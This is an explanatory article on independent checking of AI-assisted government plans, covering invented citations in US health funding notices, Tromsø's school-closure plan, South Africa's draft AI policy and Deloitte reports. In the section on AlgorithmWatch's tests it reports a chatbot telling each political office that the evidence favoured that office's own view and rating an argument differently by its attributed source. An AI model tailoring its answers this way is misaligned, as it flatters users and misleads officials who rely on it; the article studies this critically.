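# Independent checking of AI-assisted government plans and advice

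## What counts as an independent check

In an independent check of a government plan, people who did not make the plan use their own sources or methods to test it before anyone acts on it. Engineers, auditors and intelligence services used versions of this practice long before artificial intelligence (AI). It has become pressing again because officials now use AI systems to draft policy, search for evidence, summarise files, score cases and propose military targets. An AI-assisted plan is a proposal, assessment or recommendation for official action in which part of the text, evidence or analysis came from an AI system.

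Many governments have rules that call for some check on AI-assisted plans, and a few of those rules are binding, but practice varies much more than the rules do. Several of the best-known errors came to light only because people who had no part in the work checked it.

An independent check can be as simple as looking up citations, as a case from the United States shows. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required every grantee to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works, and gave seven citations on it. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and health groups that sued, looked up each one. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two of the articles did not exist and that three had real authors but named journals that had never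 published them. The nearest real articles did not support the claims either; one was a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners. The federal judge in the case, Christopher Cooper, called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", an inference from the pattern rather than a finding about how officials wrote the notices. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until the court rules on the merits. HealthDay (2026) reported that the department had already cut tens of millions of dollars in the programme's grants before the plaintiffs sued.

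Anyone in the department with a library catalogue could have done what Talmor did. Anyone at the World Bank could likewise have checked the references in its report on obesity in South Asia, which Muhammad Azam, an academic in Pakistan, came across in a WhatsApp group. At least 14 were fake, and the Bank took the report down after a journalist's inquiry, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*. In South Africa, a civil rights group and a news site exposed invented sources in the government's draft AI policy, Scroll.in reported. Such cases probably overstate the share of errors that outsiders catch, since errors that colleagues catch during drafting never make the news. But they do show that errors a simple search would have exposed can reach publication.

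### Where AI enters official work

Evidence on how officials use chatbots is patchy. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, collected what it could from public registers, press reports and freedom of information requests for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026). Some officials use AI for drafting. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying it on a pension bill and getting suggestions "even down to specific wording". Others use it for research and summary. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own staff, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, before the government began winding it down in favour of commercial products. Some use comes before any document exists. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot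 to structure his thoughts. But when his ministry received a request for the prompts, it replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister, so a checker who relied on that reply would not know there was anything to check.

Where AI enters the work matters because each use leaves a different kind of error. In drafting and evidence search, the best-known error is hallucination, false content presented as fact, such as a study that does not exist. A checker can expose it by looking up the reference. A summary can leave out something important, which a checker can find only by reading the original. When a system ranks welfare applications by fraud risk, an official can learn almost nothing from a single score about whether the system treats one group worse than another, so the checker needs results for many cases. With a proposed military target, the error may lie in an outdated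 record of what a building is used for, and the checker may have little time to find it.

### Six arrangements that people call "review"

Officials use the word "review" for arrangements that differ in who does the checking, when they do it and what they can do about problems they find.

| Arrangement | Who does it | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | A senior person or body that reads the document and redoes none of the work behind it | At the end | Can refuse approval |
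| Quality assurance | The organisation itself, by its own procedure for finding errors | During the work and before release | Can send errors back to the author |
| Human in the loop | A person who must approve or act on an AI system's output | Before each output takes effect | Can reject or change that output |
| Independent check | People who did not make the plan, with their own sources or methods | Before anyone acts on the plan | Ranges from advice to a veto |
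| Red team | A group with orders to attack the plan, or to reach its own answer from the same evidence | Usually before the decision | Usually advice only |
| Audit | A body outside the chain of command | Usually after the decision, or once a system is in use | Can demand records and publish findings |

The lines between sign-off, quality assurance and independent checking are not sharp. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the official guidance on analysis for policy, divides the work among a commissioner who asks for it, an analyst, an assurer and an approver. On a small job one person may hold several of these roles, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. The approver's role is close to what most people mean by sign-off, but the approver must scrutinise the assurer's work as well as the analyst's. The assurer does quality assurance. This becomes an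 independent check if the assurer also compares the results with independent sources, which the guidance lists as something assurance "may include", but not if the assurer only reads through the analyst's own tests.

A red team that works from the same evidence as the planners can find bad reasoning but will tend to accept any factual errors in that evidence. The same is true of a devil's advocate, a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view whether or not they share the objection.

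AI guidance mentions having a human in the loop more than any other arrangement, but Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in investigations, thinks a risk manager learns very little from it. *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and removed them, but somebody filed the uncorrected draft. The human review had worked but made no difference, because nothing tied the lawyer's approval to a particular version of the document.

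### "Check the outputs"

AlgorithmWatch mainly criticises official guidance for telling officials to check chatbot output without telling them what to look for. The UK Government's *AI Playbook* (2025) asks for "meaningful human control at the right stages" and for humans to validate high-risk decisions. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* says of outputs, "Review and validate them before using them." AlgorithmWatch found similar wording in German and EU documents. An official can technically comply with such guidance by skimming a text and approving it.

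Checking facts is not enough either, because a chatbot's answer can pass a fact-check and still favour one side. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one, the supposed author was a policy analyst answering two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI. The email from a centre-left politician's office favoured strong regulation, the one from a centre-right politician's office worried about compliance costs, and both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, both times with medium confidence. The emails differed in their stated worries as well as their senders, so the test cannot show how much each affected the answers, and AlgorithmWatch reports that other swaps of this kind changed nothing. In a cleaner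 test, the model rated the strength of the same argument for nuclear power at 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power.

The group's own remedy followed in August 2026, when Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* asked each team to name an owner for any chatbot use that could shape a decision, and a different person to check it. The owner varies the prompts, looks for alternatives without AI, and keeps a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or distrusted, and which other ways of framing the issue it considered. The checker reads the record beside the output and sends the work back if nobody challenged the chatbot's answers. Work with no trace of prompts, checks and changes is not cleared. Helming and Marsh mean this to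 prevent rubber-stamping, which they define as formal approval "without meaningful review". The whole team also periodically reviews a sample of its outputs and records.

This is far more specific than "review and validate", although Helming and Marsh illustrate it with invented scenes in a transport department, not a trial. It is quality assurance and falls short of an independent check, because the checker works largely from a record that the owner wrote and may be the owner's manager, as in the invented scenes. The lasting benefit may be to an outsider who comes later, who will at least be able to see where the AI was used.

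### Five tests

A check is more likely to catch an error if the checkers have their own sources and their own method, work outside the author's chain of command, have enough time, and can stop the plan.

Hopkins gives a good example of an independent check on sources from a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*. AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had never worked on them. Opposing counsel obtained a separate transcript, found 39 discrepancies and then contacted the transcriber. "Nobody spotted it by staring harder at the same document," Hopkins writes. Busy readers could once reasonably rely on names, signatures and official formats, but AI makes these easy to imitate.

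The fullest thinking on method and chain of command comes from software engineering. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written in the early 1990s by a committee studying the Space Shuttle's flight software, sets out what makes a testing team independent. Technical independence requires testers who did not build the system to form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they should test the tool too, in case it hides the errors they are looking for. An official who asks a chatbot to check a brief it helped to write is sharing a tool in this way. Managerial independence means that the testers choose what to examine, and financial independence means that the developers do not control the testers' budget. The US Navy had one laboratory write the software for its Trident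 submarines and another test it. The committee put "embedded" testers at the opposite extreme. They report to the same managers as the developers and risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

The US Air Force told the committee that the further the testers were from the developers, the later their findings arrived. A ministry with a brief due on Friday will therefore be tempted to have it checked by someone who works closely with the person who wrote it.

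Time is also short because AI can shift work onto experienced officials. Hopkins gives the example of AI saving ten minutes of drafting and an experienced official then spending fifteen on sources and versions. Extra drafts cost very little, but adding experienced officials is expensive. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts who run out of time to deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner what remains. This is sensible, but it allows a plan to go ahead largely unchecked as long as the commissioner is told.

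The power to stop the plan is the most contested of the five. The lawyer Arthur Sidney argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise or time to challenge a system, and that somebody must be able to suspend it. In *Human review*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, likewise wants reviewers with the "authority and independence to challenge decisions". Auditors have long been warier of this power. In INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the founding statement of the world's national audit offices, they accepted that an audit before the fact can prevent damage, but warned that it creates too much work and blurs responsibility. A minister whose plan needed the auditor's approval can blame the auditor if it fails. The declaration therefore leaves the decision with the government, gives auditors access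 to financial records, and expects the audited body to reply to their findings within a set time. A duty to reply is weaker than a veto, but it stops officials from ignoring an objection.

Talmor's work on the pregnancy-prevention notices largely meets these standards. She had her own sources and method, no obligations to the department, and weeks to do the work. The judge provided the power to stop the policy. But she started after the department had published, so her work was closer to an audit than to a check made beforehand.

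### How errors get past two reviewers

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why independence matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose a plan rests on 20 essential facts, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are unrelated. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 67%. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

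A reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 40%. A second reviewer who is equally good and fully independent of the first misses 40% of those, which leaves 16% of the original errors. But if both reviewers trust the same database or AI summary, the second might miss 80% of what the first missed, which leaves 32%. Mistakes that two checkers share because they rely on the same data, model or assumptions are called correlated errors.

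| Reviewers | Errors that survive | Chance that the plan still has an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% |
| One | 40% | 15% |
| Two, independent | 16% | 6% |
| Two, with correlated errors | 32% | 12% |

The second reviewer in the bottom row could still catch 60% of all errors, the same as the first reviewer, by finding about 87% of the errors that the first had already caught. A manager who tested the two separately would see the same catch rate for both and notice no problem.

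These numbers are assumptions, and measured catch rates would have to come from experiments with real reviewers. The 2% is not outlandish for citations. Fortune (2026) reported that most papers in one tally of fabricated references had only one or two among several dozen, though the tally counted only papers with at least one. Real errors also cluster. In the pregnancy-prevention notices, five of seven citations failed, and the department had conceded a "near absence" of body literacy standards nationwide, so there may have been little genuine research to cite. When errors cluster, fewer plans contain any, but those that do contain several, so checking even two or three references in such a plan has a good chance of finding an error.

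Two reviewers can end up with the same blind spot through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Asking a second chatbot can have the same result. In one of Helming and Marsh's invented scenes, a junior official with a long list of claims to verify suggests putting them to several chatbots to see whether the answers differ. Differences would be informative, but agreement may only mean that the systems were trained on similar text or that colleagues wrote similar prompts. Helming and Marsh advise teams to treat such agreement as "shared influence", not consensus.

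## Plans drafted inside government: Tromsø's schools and South Africa's AI policy

One of the best-documented cases of false references in a government plan comes from Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway. On 18 February 2025 its administration opened a public consultation on closing several schools and nurseries. Five weeks later, staff at the local university found that some research cited in the consultation paper did not exist. The professional services firm PwC wrote the fullest account of how this happened, *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), for the municipality and delivered it on 30 June. Journalists at two local newspapers have since described their own investigations, and the journalists at one paper, iTromsø, report much wider use of AI than PwC does.

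### How the references got into the plan

Tromsø had good reason to review its schools. The proposal, Tromsø kommune's *Strukturdokument* (2025), lists 35 schools and 84 nurseries, and reports that they were using 46% of capacity in rural areas and 71% in the town. The council had decided in October 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. In January 2024 the chief executive's management group set up a project to plan a new structure, and a working group of three did most of the writing. The leader came from another department. The group's schools specialist left in September 2024, and a former head teacher, hired as a consultant, took over. Several people told PwC that the project had too little expertise in schools and finance, and too few people who could write. The project encouraged its members to use AI to make the writing easier, and they mostly used ChatGPT from private accounts.

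Someone gave ChatGPT a finished text on school sizes to summarise and then asked it for sources. Some of the references it supplied were to publications that do not exist. The author was looking for research to fit claims already written, whereas authors normally read a study before writing a claim based on it.

The research section of the consultation paper, Tromsø kommune's *Ny barnehage- og skolestruktur* (2025), contained seven false references that looked ordinary. One was to a book on recruitment in Norwegian education, supposedly from Gyldendal, a real Oslo publisher. Another was to a book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor of education whose name readers in the field would have recognised and probably found reassuring. Nordahl said he had been misinterpreted before, but had "never experienced being quoted on something I have never written" (AI Incident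 Database, *Incident 1009*).

### The checks that missed them

Early in the project the working group listed 21 risks and scored each by multiplying its likelihood by its consequences, for a maximum of 25. Five risks, including resistance from local communities and a lack of political support, tied for the highest score of 15. The list did not include AI or poor quality assurance. Most of the risks were about public acceptance of the plan or finishing the project on time, and only a few were about errors in the plan itself. People in the project knew about the danger of using AI, since members were reminded in the notes of the group's 22nd meeting to be scrupulous when they used it. But the group never updated the list, and nobody was responsible for addressing that danger.

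The municipality also adopted a written AI policy on 2 September 2024. It required staff never to trust that AI text was correct, to "always check and be critical", and to label AI text that no human had reviewed. The municipality announced the policy in a news item on its intranet, with a link but no explanation of the contents, and gave no training. PwC points out that the policy arrived halfway through the project, so it may not have been in force when somebody asked ChatGPT for sources. It would probably have made little difference. "Always check" is the kind of instruction AlgorithmWatch criticises in other governments' guidance. PwC later recommended that the municipality specify what quality assurance of AI-generated text involves and who is responsible for it.

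In practice, each author checked their own text. Other members of the project chose what to read, and PwC heard that the three members of the working group seldom read one another's drafts. British guidance on government analysis never allows analysts to assure their own work. The working group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but had not finished.

A reader of the consultation paper's working draft left a comment asking whether AI had generated the sources, but no one followed it up. PwC attributes this partly to the lack of a quality assurance system, since no single person in the working group was responsible for dealing with such comments. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), by journalists at the newspaper iTromsø, lists an article whose headline places a warning about source errors two months before publication. If that was the same warning, the group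 had two months to look up seven titles.

Managers had the last chance to check the documents before the consultation. The chief executive, the director of education and one of the two heads of the schools section received them on Friday 14 February. The project presented the plan to the heads of the municipality's units on Monday, and the consultation opened on Tuesday. Managers told PwC that they had not had enough time to read the documents properly. The working group had also lost time, because the deadline was brought forward by two days.

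More time might not have helped much, though. The other head of the schools section had received a draft two weeks early because of a holiday, and the references still went out. PwC doubts that senior managers can find errors of this kind by reading a plan at all, because the expertise lies with the caseworkers below them. The education department had a six-stage procedure for plans going to politicians, but some of the working group had never heard of it. Its quality assurance stage required a manager to read the text and check the wording of the proposed decision. This amounted to sign-off, because a manager could have followed the procedure exactly and approved the seven references without looking up any of them.

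### How university staff found the errors

Staff in teacher education at the University of Tromsø caught the errors while preparing a response to the consultation. They wanted to comment on the research but could not find it. Rypeng, Endresen and colleagues (2026), journalists at the rival newspaper Nordlys, credit three education researchers with the work in their account, *Kommunedirektøren og anbudsskandalen*. The findings reached both newspapers on the evening of 26 March, and both published the next day.

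iTromsø repeated the check before publishing. Its reporters searched the web, university archives, a library catalogue and Norway's national register of research publications, and they telephoned researchers named in the references. They later tried software that is supposed to recognise AI-generated writing. One product, ZeroGPT, found little AI text in the school report but estimated that AI had generated 9 of its 18 references. Chat logs that the newspaper obtained months afterwards showed that ChatGPT had in fact written a lot of the text. A detector's estimate is also a poor substitute for a catalogue when the question is whether a book exists. The newspaper built a detector of its own, which it says did better, but it would only tell readers that passages resembled AI-generated text.

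The university staff's check was truly independent, unlike that of the lawyer who looked up the citations in the American funding notices. The staff had their own sources and owed nothing to the project, and they checked the plan before the council voted on it. They had no power to stop the plan, but publicity stopped it within days. The check was also partly luck, because the municipality had not asked anyone to verify the references. Residents had already attended public meetings about a plan whose research section was partly fictional. Giske and colleagues report that many parents and school staff at those meetings thought the factual basis was weak. Their complaints first led the newspaper to look closely at the text, but it took someone who knew the literature to show that sources did not exist.

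Besides the problems with references, Giske and colleagues found pages copied from other reports without credit, and the newspaper reported 100 arithmetical errors in the school documents. An office that doesn't look up references is unlikely to check its sums, so for a reader with little time, a false reference is useful evidence that the rest of the document needs checking too.

### Did the false sources change the proposal?

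PwC concluded that the false references did not affect the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. The references were in a section on how school size relates to quality, and the proposal followed the council's direction regardless of what that section contained. PwC added that the references could still damage trust in the municipality.

This argument has some merit, and the order of events supports it better than the council's decision does. If somebody asked for sources only after the text on school sizes was finished, the sources cannot have shaped that text. But in that case the research section was there to support a conclusion the group had already reached, which should not reassure anyone who read it as evidence.

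PwC's own reason is weaker than it looks, because the 2021 decision ranked its principles on two levels and the upper level was to prevail in any conflict. The wish for fewer and larger schools was on the lower level. The upper level included the quality of teaching, children's contact with others of their age, financial sustainability, and a requirement for a systematic analysis before any change. If honest research had shown that small schools in Tromsø's circumstances taught children just as well, or better, the council's own rules would have given officials a reason to hesitate. PwC describes this ranking but does not consider what it means for the finding.

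Deciding to have fewer schools also does not settle which ones to close. iTromsø counted eight schools on the closure list. PwC found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure, or how the proposal's criteria related to the council's principles. The group had spent a lot of time on a matrix for scoring every school and nursery. It dropped the matrix because the factors were hard to put into numbers, but left the description of it in the consultation paper. Because the basis for the choice of schools is unclear, it is hard to be confident that AI did not affect it.

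The chat logs add to the doubt. The municipality at first refused to release them. iTromsø argued that the public could request them because the municipality had already sent them to PwC, and the county governor, who hears such appeals, agreed in the autumn of 2025. Giske and colleagues describe several hundred pages, in which the project leader told ChatGPT not to quality-assure text and sources. In one headline that September, iTromsø reported that the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools it could close, though this does not prove that anyone took the advice. The journalists were also writing an entry for a prize, and they are inconsistent about how much AI was used, saying in one place that ChatGPT generated the entire report and in another that it generated only part. Still, the logs point to much wider use than the single episode that PwC describes, a summary followed by a request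 for sources.

PwC acknowledged the limits of its work. It had limited time and could assess matters only at a general level. It chose documents in consultation with the municipality, which was paying for the evaluation, and did not verify what people told it. It examined systems rather than individuals' actions, and only up to the day of publication. It also warned that other sources might have led to different conclusions. Such an evaluation can support PwC's statement that there are no grounds for claiming that the invented sources affected the outcome, but not its heading saying that the use of AI had no effect on the proposal.

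### What the municipality did next

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the plan. The director of education, Kari Henriksen, stepped down, and Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* quotes her as accepting a leader's responsibility for errors in her area. The chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, left at the end of September 2025. Giske and colleagues list his departure among the results of the school report, but Rypeng and colleagues trace it to a procurement scandal. That scandal emerged after journalists asked how the municipality had hired the consultant on schools. They learned that it had broken the tendering rules, and went on to find much larger breaches in which the chief executive had a central role.

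Among its many recommendations, PwC said the municipality must set up a system for checking documents before they go out for consultation or to politicians, with "a genuine review of text and references". This recommendation addresses the false references most directly. PwC also recommended an AI strategy and a maturity assessment, which may be worth having, but neither ensures that anyone checks the references.

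In April 2026 the municipality started again, inviting outside suppliers to bid by 1 June to produce new evidence on the structure of its schools and nurseries. Tromsø kommune's *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026), the tender notice, calls for a "comprehensive, knowledge-based and verifiable basis" for decisions. The word "verifiable" is presumably a response to what happened the year before, but it only means that someone could check the evidence, which was also true of the seven false references. The notice requires bidders to have their taxes in order and an environmental management system. It contains nothing on the use of AI or on who will check the finished work, though the detailed tender documents could cover both. Governments that bought reports from the consultancy Deloitte have found that using an outside supplier does not remove the need for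 a checker.

### South Africa's AI policy

A year after Tromsø, South Africa published a draft national AI policy that also contained false references, though it had been approved at a much higher level. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, the cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for public comment on 10 April. The news site News24 then checked the bibliography and found at least six of the 67 academic references were false. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on 27 April. He called the references an "unacceptable lapse" and said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had used a generative AI tool without verifying its output. This is an inference, like the American judge's remark about the funding notices. Nobody has published anything like PwC's evaluation, so it is not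 known who used which tool, or for what.

The false references cited nonexistent articles in real journals, so checking only that the journals existed would not have exposed them. News24 asked the editors of three of the journals, including *AI & Society*, and all three confirmed that their journals had never published the articles. Six references were found to be false, but the status of the other 61 is unclear.

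They were also harder to catch by sampling than Tromsø's. If exactly six of 67 references are false, somebody who looks up five at random has a 38% chance of hitting at least one of them, because

1 − (61/67 × 60/66 × 59/65 × 58/64 × 57/63) ≈ 38%.

Ten lookups raise the chance of finding a false reference to 64%, and twenty raise it to 89%. In Tromsø, if the 18 references that iTromsø ran through the detector were the full list and seven of them were false, three lookups would have had an 80% chance of finding one. A quick sample therefore works well when someone has asked a chatbot for most of the sources, but it can easily miss a few false references among many real ones. In South Africa, it would have been sensible to check every reference, which would have taken one person less than six hours at five minutes each.

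Malatsi withdrew the whole policy instead of deleting six references. The withdrawal left South Africa without a national framework for AI or a date for a new draft. Correcting the references would have been quicker, and most of the proposals may not have depended on them. But the department could not have known that without reviewing the evidence for each proposal, and a corrected bibliography would have made the draft look better supported than anyone knew it to be.

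### What cabinet approval tested

The draft proposed a National AI Commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson, a safety institute and an insurance fund. Ministers deciding whether to publish such a plan can debate what the new bodies would cost, which department would control them, and whether the government wants to be associated with them. Cabinet approval is a reasonable test of those things, but looking up journal articles would be a poor use of cabinet meetings.

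The approvals may still have done harm, because each one made the document look better tested without adding a test of the references. The Next Web reports that the draft had already been through civil servants, consultations with specialists and review by the minister. Ministers could easily have assumed that someone had checked the sources at one of those stages, and the public could have assumed that the cabinet had. Malatsi promised consequences for those responsible for quality assurance as well as for the drafters, which suggests that some officials were supposed to find errors. It is not public what, if anything, they did to check the bibliography.

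A cabinet could ask for the name of someone outside the drafting team who has looked up every reference, and the date they did so. This is a more modest request than verification and would take ministers a minute. The chief executive in Tromsø could have asked for the same on that Friday in February, and an honest answer would have been that someone had started on the list but not finished.

Even experts can miss invented references if they don't look them up. According to The Next Web, GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found over 100 invented references in at least 53 of them. The reviewers presumably knew much more about AI than the average minister, but they were judging the research and probably took the references on trust.

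### Others who looked up the references

Outsiders also did the checking in three similar cases. When the White House published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025, reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that several cited studies did not exist. One supposed author told them she had not written the paper attributed to her. The White House blamed formatting. In Canada, journalists at the public broadcaster CBC and academics at Memorial University found invented sources in the Education Accord, a long-term plan for the schools of Newfoundland and Labrador. Researchers at a German university of applied sciences found references that did not lead to any source in reports by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported the findings.

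These people needed only a published document with references and enough interest in the subject to look one up. If an official puts the same invented study into a confidential briefing for a minister, no such readers will see it.

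## Reports bought from consultants: Deloitte in Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Governments often hire consultants to get an opinion from people who had no part in the original work. A consultant's report is sometimes an independent check on that work, but a firm can test a department's system thoroughly and still deliver a report that nobody outside the firm has tested. This happened in Australia in 2025, when Deloitte reviewed a computerised system for penalising welfare recipients.

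### A check on a welfare system

Australians on unemployment payments must meet conditions such as looking for work. Since July 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules applied largely by software, has penalised people who do not. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the framework followed the law and government policy, whether its software was reliable, and whether the department supervised it properly.

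Deloitte had its own methods and had not written the rules it was testing. Its staff read the department's documents, interviewed officials and analysed the code. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a catalogue of over 370 rules in the software that the department had not consistently linked to any law or policy. Two flaws had gone unnoticed for more than five years, and the department introduced a third while trying to fix one of them. Together, the three flaws had harmed at least 1,326 people. The law reserved some decisions for the department's secretary or a delegate, but Deloitte could not find any record of a human making them. It concluded that it could not give the assurance the department had asked for.

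On the limitations page of the corrected edition, Deloitte describes the work as advisory and says it was not done to Australian assurance standards, although it called the report's shorter companion document a "Statement of Assurance". Deloitte also warns that it had generally not tried to verify the report's academic sources.

### How Christopher Rudge found the errors

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and noticed that it cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that he had never heard of. He listed some 20 errors, according to Above the Law's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report*, and told journalists. The first story appeared on 22 August 2025. Burton Crawford confirmed that she had not written either of the two books the report attributed to her. An article it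 attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, did not seem to exist either.

Rudge then found an invented quotation from a court case. In that case, Deanna Amato had challenged a debt raised under Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that made unlawful claims against welfare recipients. Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 for a quotation from "Justice Davis" on the evidence officials need before claiming a debt. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reports that the judge was Jennifer Davies, that the case ended in orders agreed by the two sides, and that those orders have no paragraph 25 or 26. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to a migration dispute.

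Deloitte first replied that the content of every article was accurate and that "a few titles did not fully match". It supplied replacement references, including real chapters by Burton Crawford. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of them, told the newspaper that they did not support one of Deloitte's statements and might support two others, but only in a general way. She did not think the statements came from reading her work.

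Deloitte made a similar substitution in the companion document, its *Statement of Assurance* (2025). The June version cited one of the invented books as an example of the academic literature Deloitte had reviewed. The September version kept the sentence but cited a work by Terry Carney, another welfare law scholar, in the footnote. Because Deloitte could replace the source so easily, the footnote is weak evidence of what the consultants read.

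### The late disclosure

The department had assessed a tool based on ChatGPT and approved it for Deloitte's analysis of the framework's code. It did not know that the team had also used AI just before delivering the report, once to shorten a summary of the Amato case and once to complete and format citations. Deloitte described these two tasks in a letter of 2 September, released under freedom of information law in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. A chatbot asked to complete a citation can invent the missing details, but nobody treated either task as risky, perhaps because both sound like clerical work.

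The same letter gave the impression that Deloitte had already told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this in a reply included in the department's *Documents released under FOI*. She accepted that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but said it had "at no point" told the department that AI was responsible. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte repaid the instalment.

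The corrected report, published on 3 October, added a disclosure that Deloitte had used generative AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte described the disclosure as a record of the code-analysis tool the department had approved, and did not mention the work on citations. Readers who relied on the disclosure would therefore have suspected the code analysis, although the known errors came from elsewhere.

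Deloitte has also given two accounts of its own checking. In the September letter it said that staff had reviewed the AI output, as their training required, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In an October apology from its Australian chief executive, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A government deciding whether to hire the firm again would want to know whether staff followed the procedure. If they did and still missed a nonexistent book, the procedure is too weak, but if they didn't, Deloitte needs a way to notice when that happens.

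### Which findings rested on the removed sources?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The journalist's first query to the department listed the pages that cited the two invented Burton Crawford books. If the page numbers stayed the same in the corrected edition, the report cited the books in five of its six chapters of analysis, including the ones on legal traceability, software defects and governance.

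Even so, the main findings about the software do not seem to depend on them. Deloitte used the department's own catalogue of rules as evidence that the rules lacked a consistent legal basis, and the department had found the three flaws through its internal checks. Deleting a reference to a book about administrative justice does not affect this evidence. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, also examined the framework. Its report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, found that agencies had cancelled people's payments unlawfully, as Austaxpolicy notes. This supports Deloitte's general picture, although the two investigations were not wholly separate, since both drew on problems that the department had reported itself.

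Deloitte's reply is less convincing for the parts of the report that depended on published sources. The report used academic literature and a comparison with other countries to decide what a good compliance system looks like, and one of the invented books appeared in the chapter on modern programme design. The report also cited an article by Carney, under the wrong title, to justify design principles such as modularity. According to the journalist's query, the article argues against imposing excessive conditions on welfare. Modular software may still be a good idea, but Deloitte needed another reason for recommending it. Brookes reported the international comparison as a standout finding in *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier*. None of the errors shows that the comparison is wrong, but someone should check it before relying on it.

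The invented quotation is harder to dismiss as a formatting error. A review of whether a system is lawful needs an accurate account of the law, and Deloitte had presented a settlement as a judge's reasoning. Deloitte rewrote the passage and itself decided, perhaps rightly, to keep its conclusions.

### A health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan by Deloitte for dealing with its shortage of doctors and nurses. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. The government paid in eight instalments, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The plan stayed on the government's website for six months before a local news site reported any problem.

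The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to research that did not exist or could not be found. Its reporter searched academic databases and contacted people named as authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, was cited as a co-author of a study of whether a programme to keep nurses in rural areas was worth the cost. She said her team had researched rural nursing but "never did do a cost-effectiveness analysis" and had never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, cited as an author of another paper, said that it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

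Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI "selectively" to support a few citations and that the corrections would not affect the findings. This is easy to believe for one of the four citations, which supported the uncontroversial claim that the pandemic increased the stress on respiratory therapists. The supposed studies by MacLeod and Tomblin Murphy supported the claims that incentives to stay cost less than recruiting and training replacements, and that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. A health department might well use such claims to decide how to spend its budget. They may be true, but without a real study the plan gives less reason to believe them.

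The health department has a different defence. It says the plan's lasting value is its model for forecasting how many workers each occupation will need, and that the false citations did not affect the model. This is plausible, since a forecast of staff numbers would not normally use a paper about stress. However, The Independent tested only the citations, so its work is not evidence for or against the forecasts.

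### Who could investigate Deloitte?

The province told Deloitte to review its own citations and report back, and also consulted the firm about what to tell the press. Internal emails obtained for *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) show that a draft statement to The Independent carried a note saying the health minister, her deputy and "Deloitte" had approved it. Less than an hour later, a press officer wrote that Deloitte had asked for "a small edit". The minister was not comfortable with the result and wrote her own statement, which the government sent out. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timetable of the citation review, but the government blacked out both the draft and the edit, so outsiders cannot check this. It is reasonable to check a date with a supplier, but much harder to defend asking it to approve a statement about its own errors.

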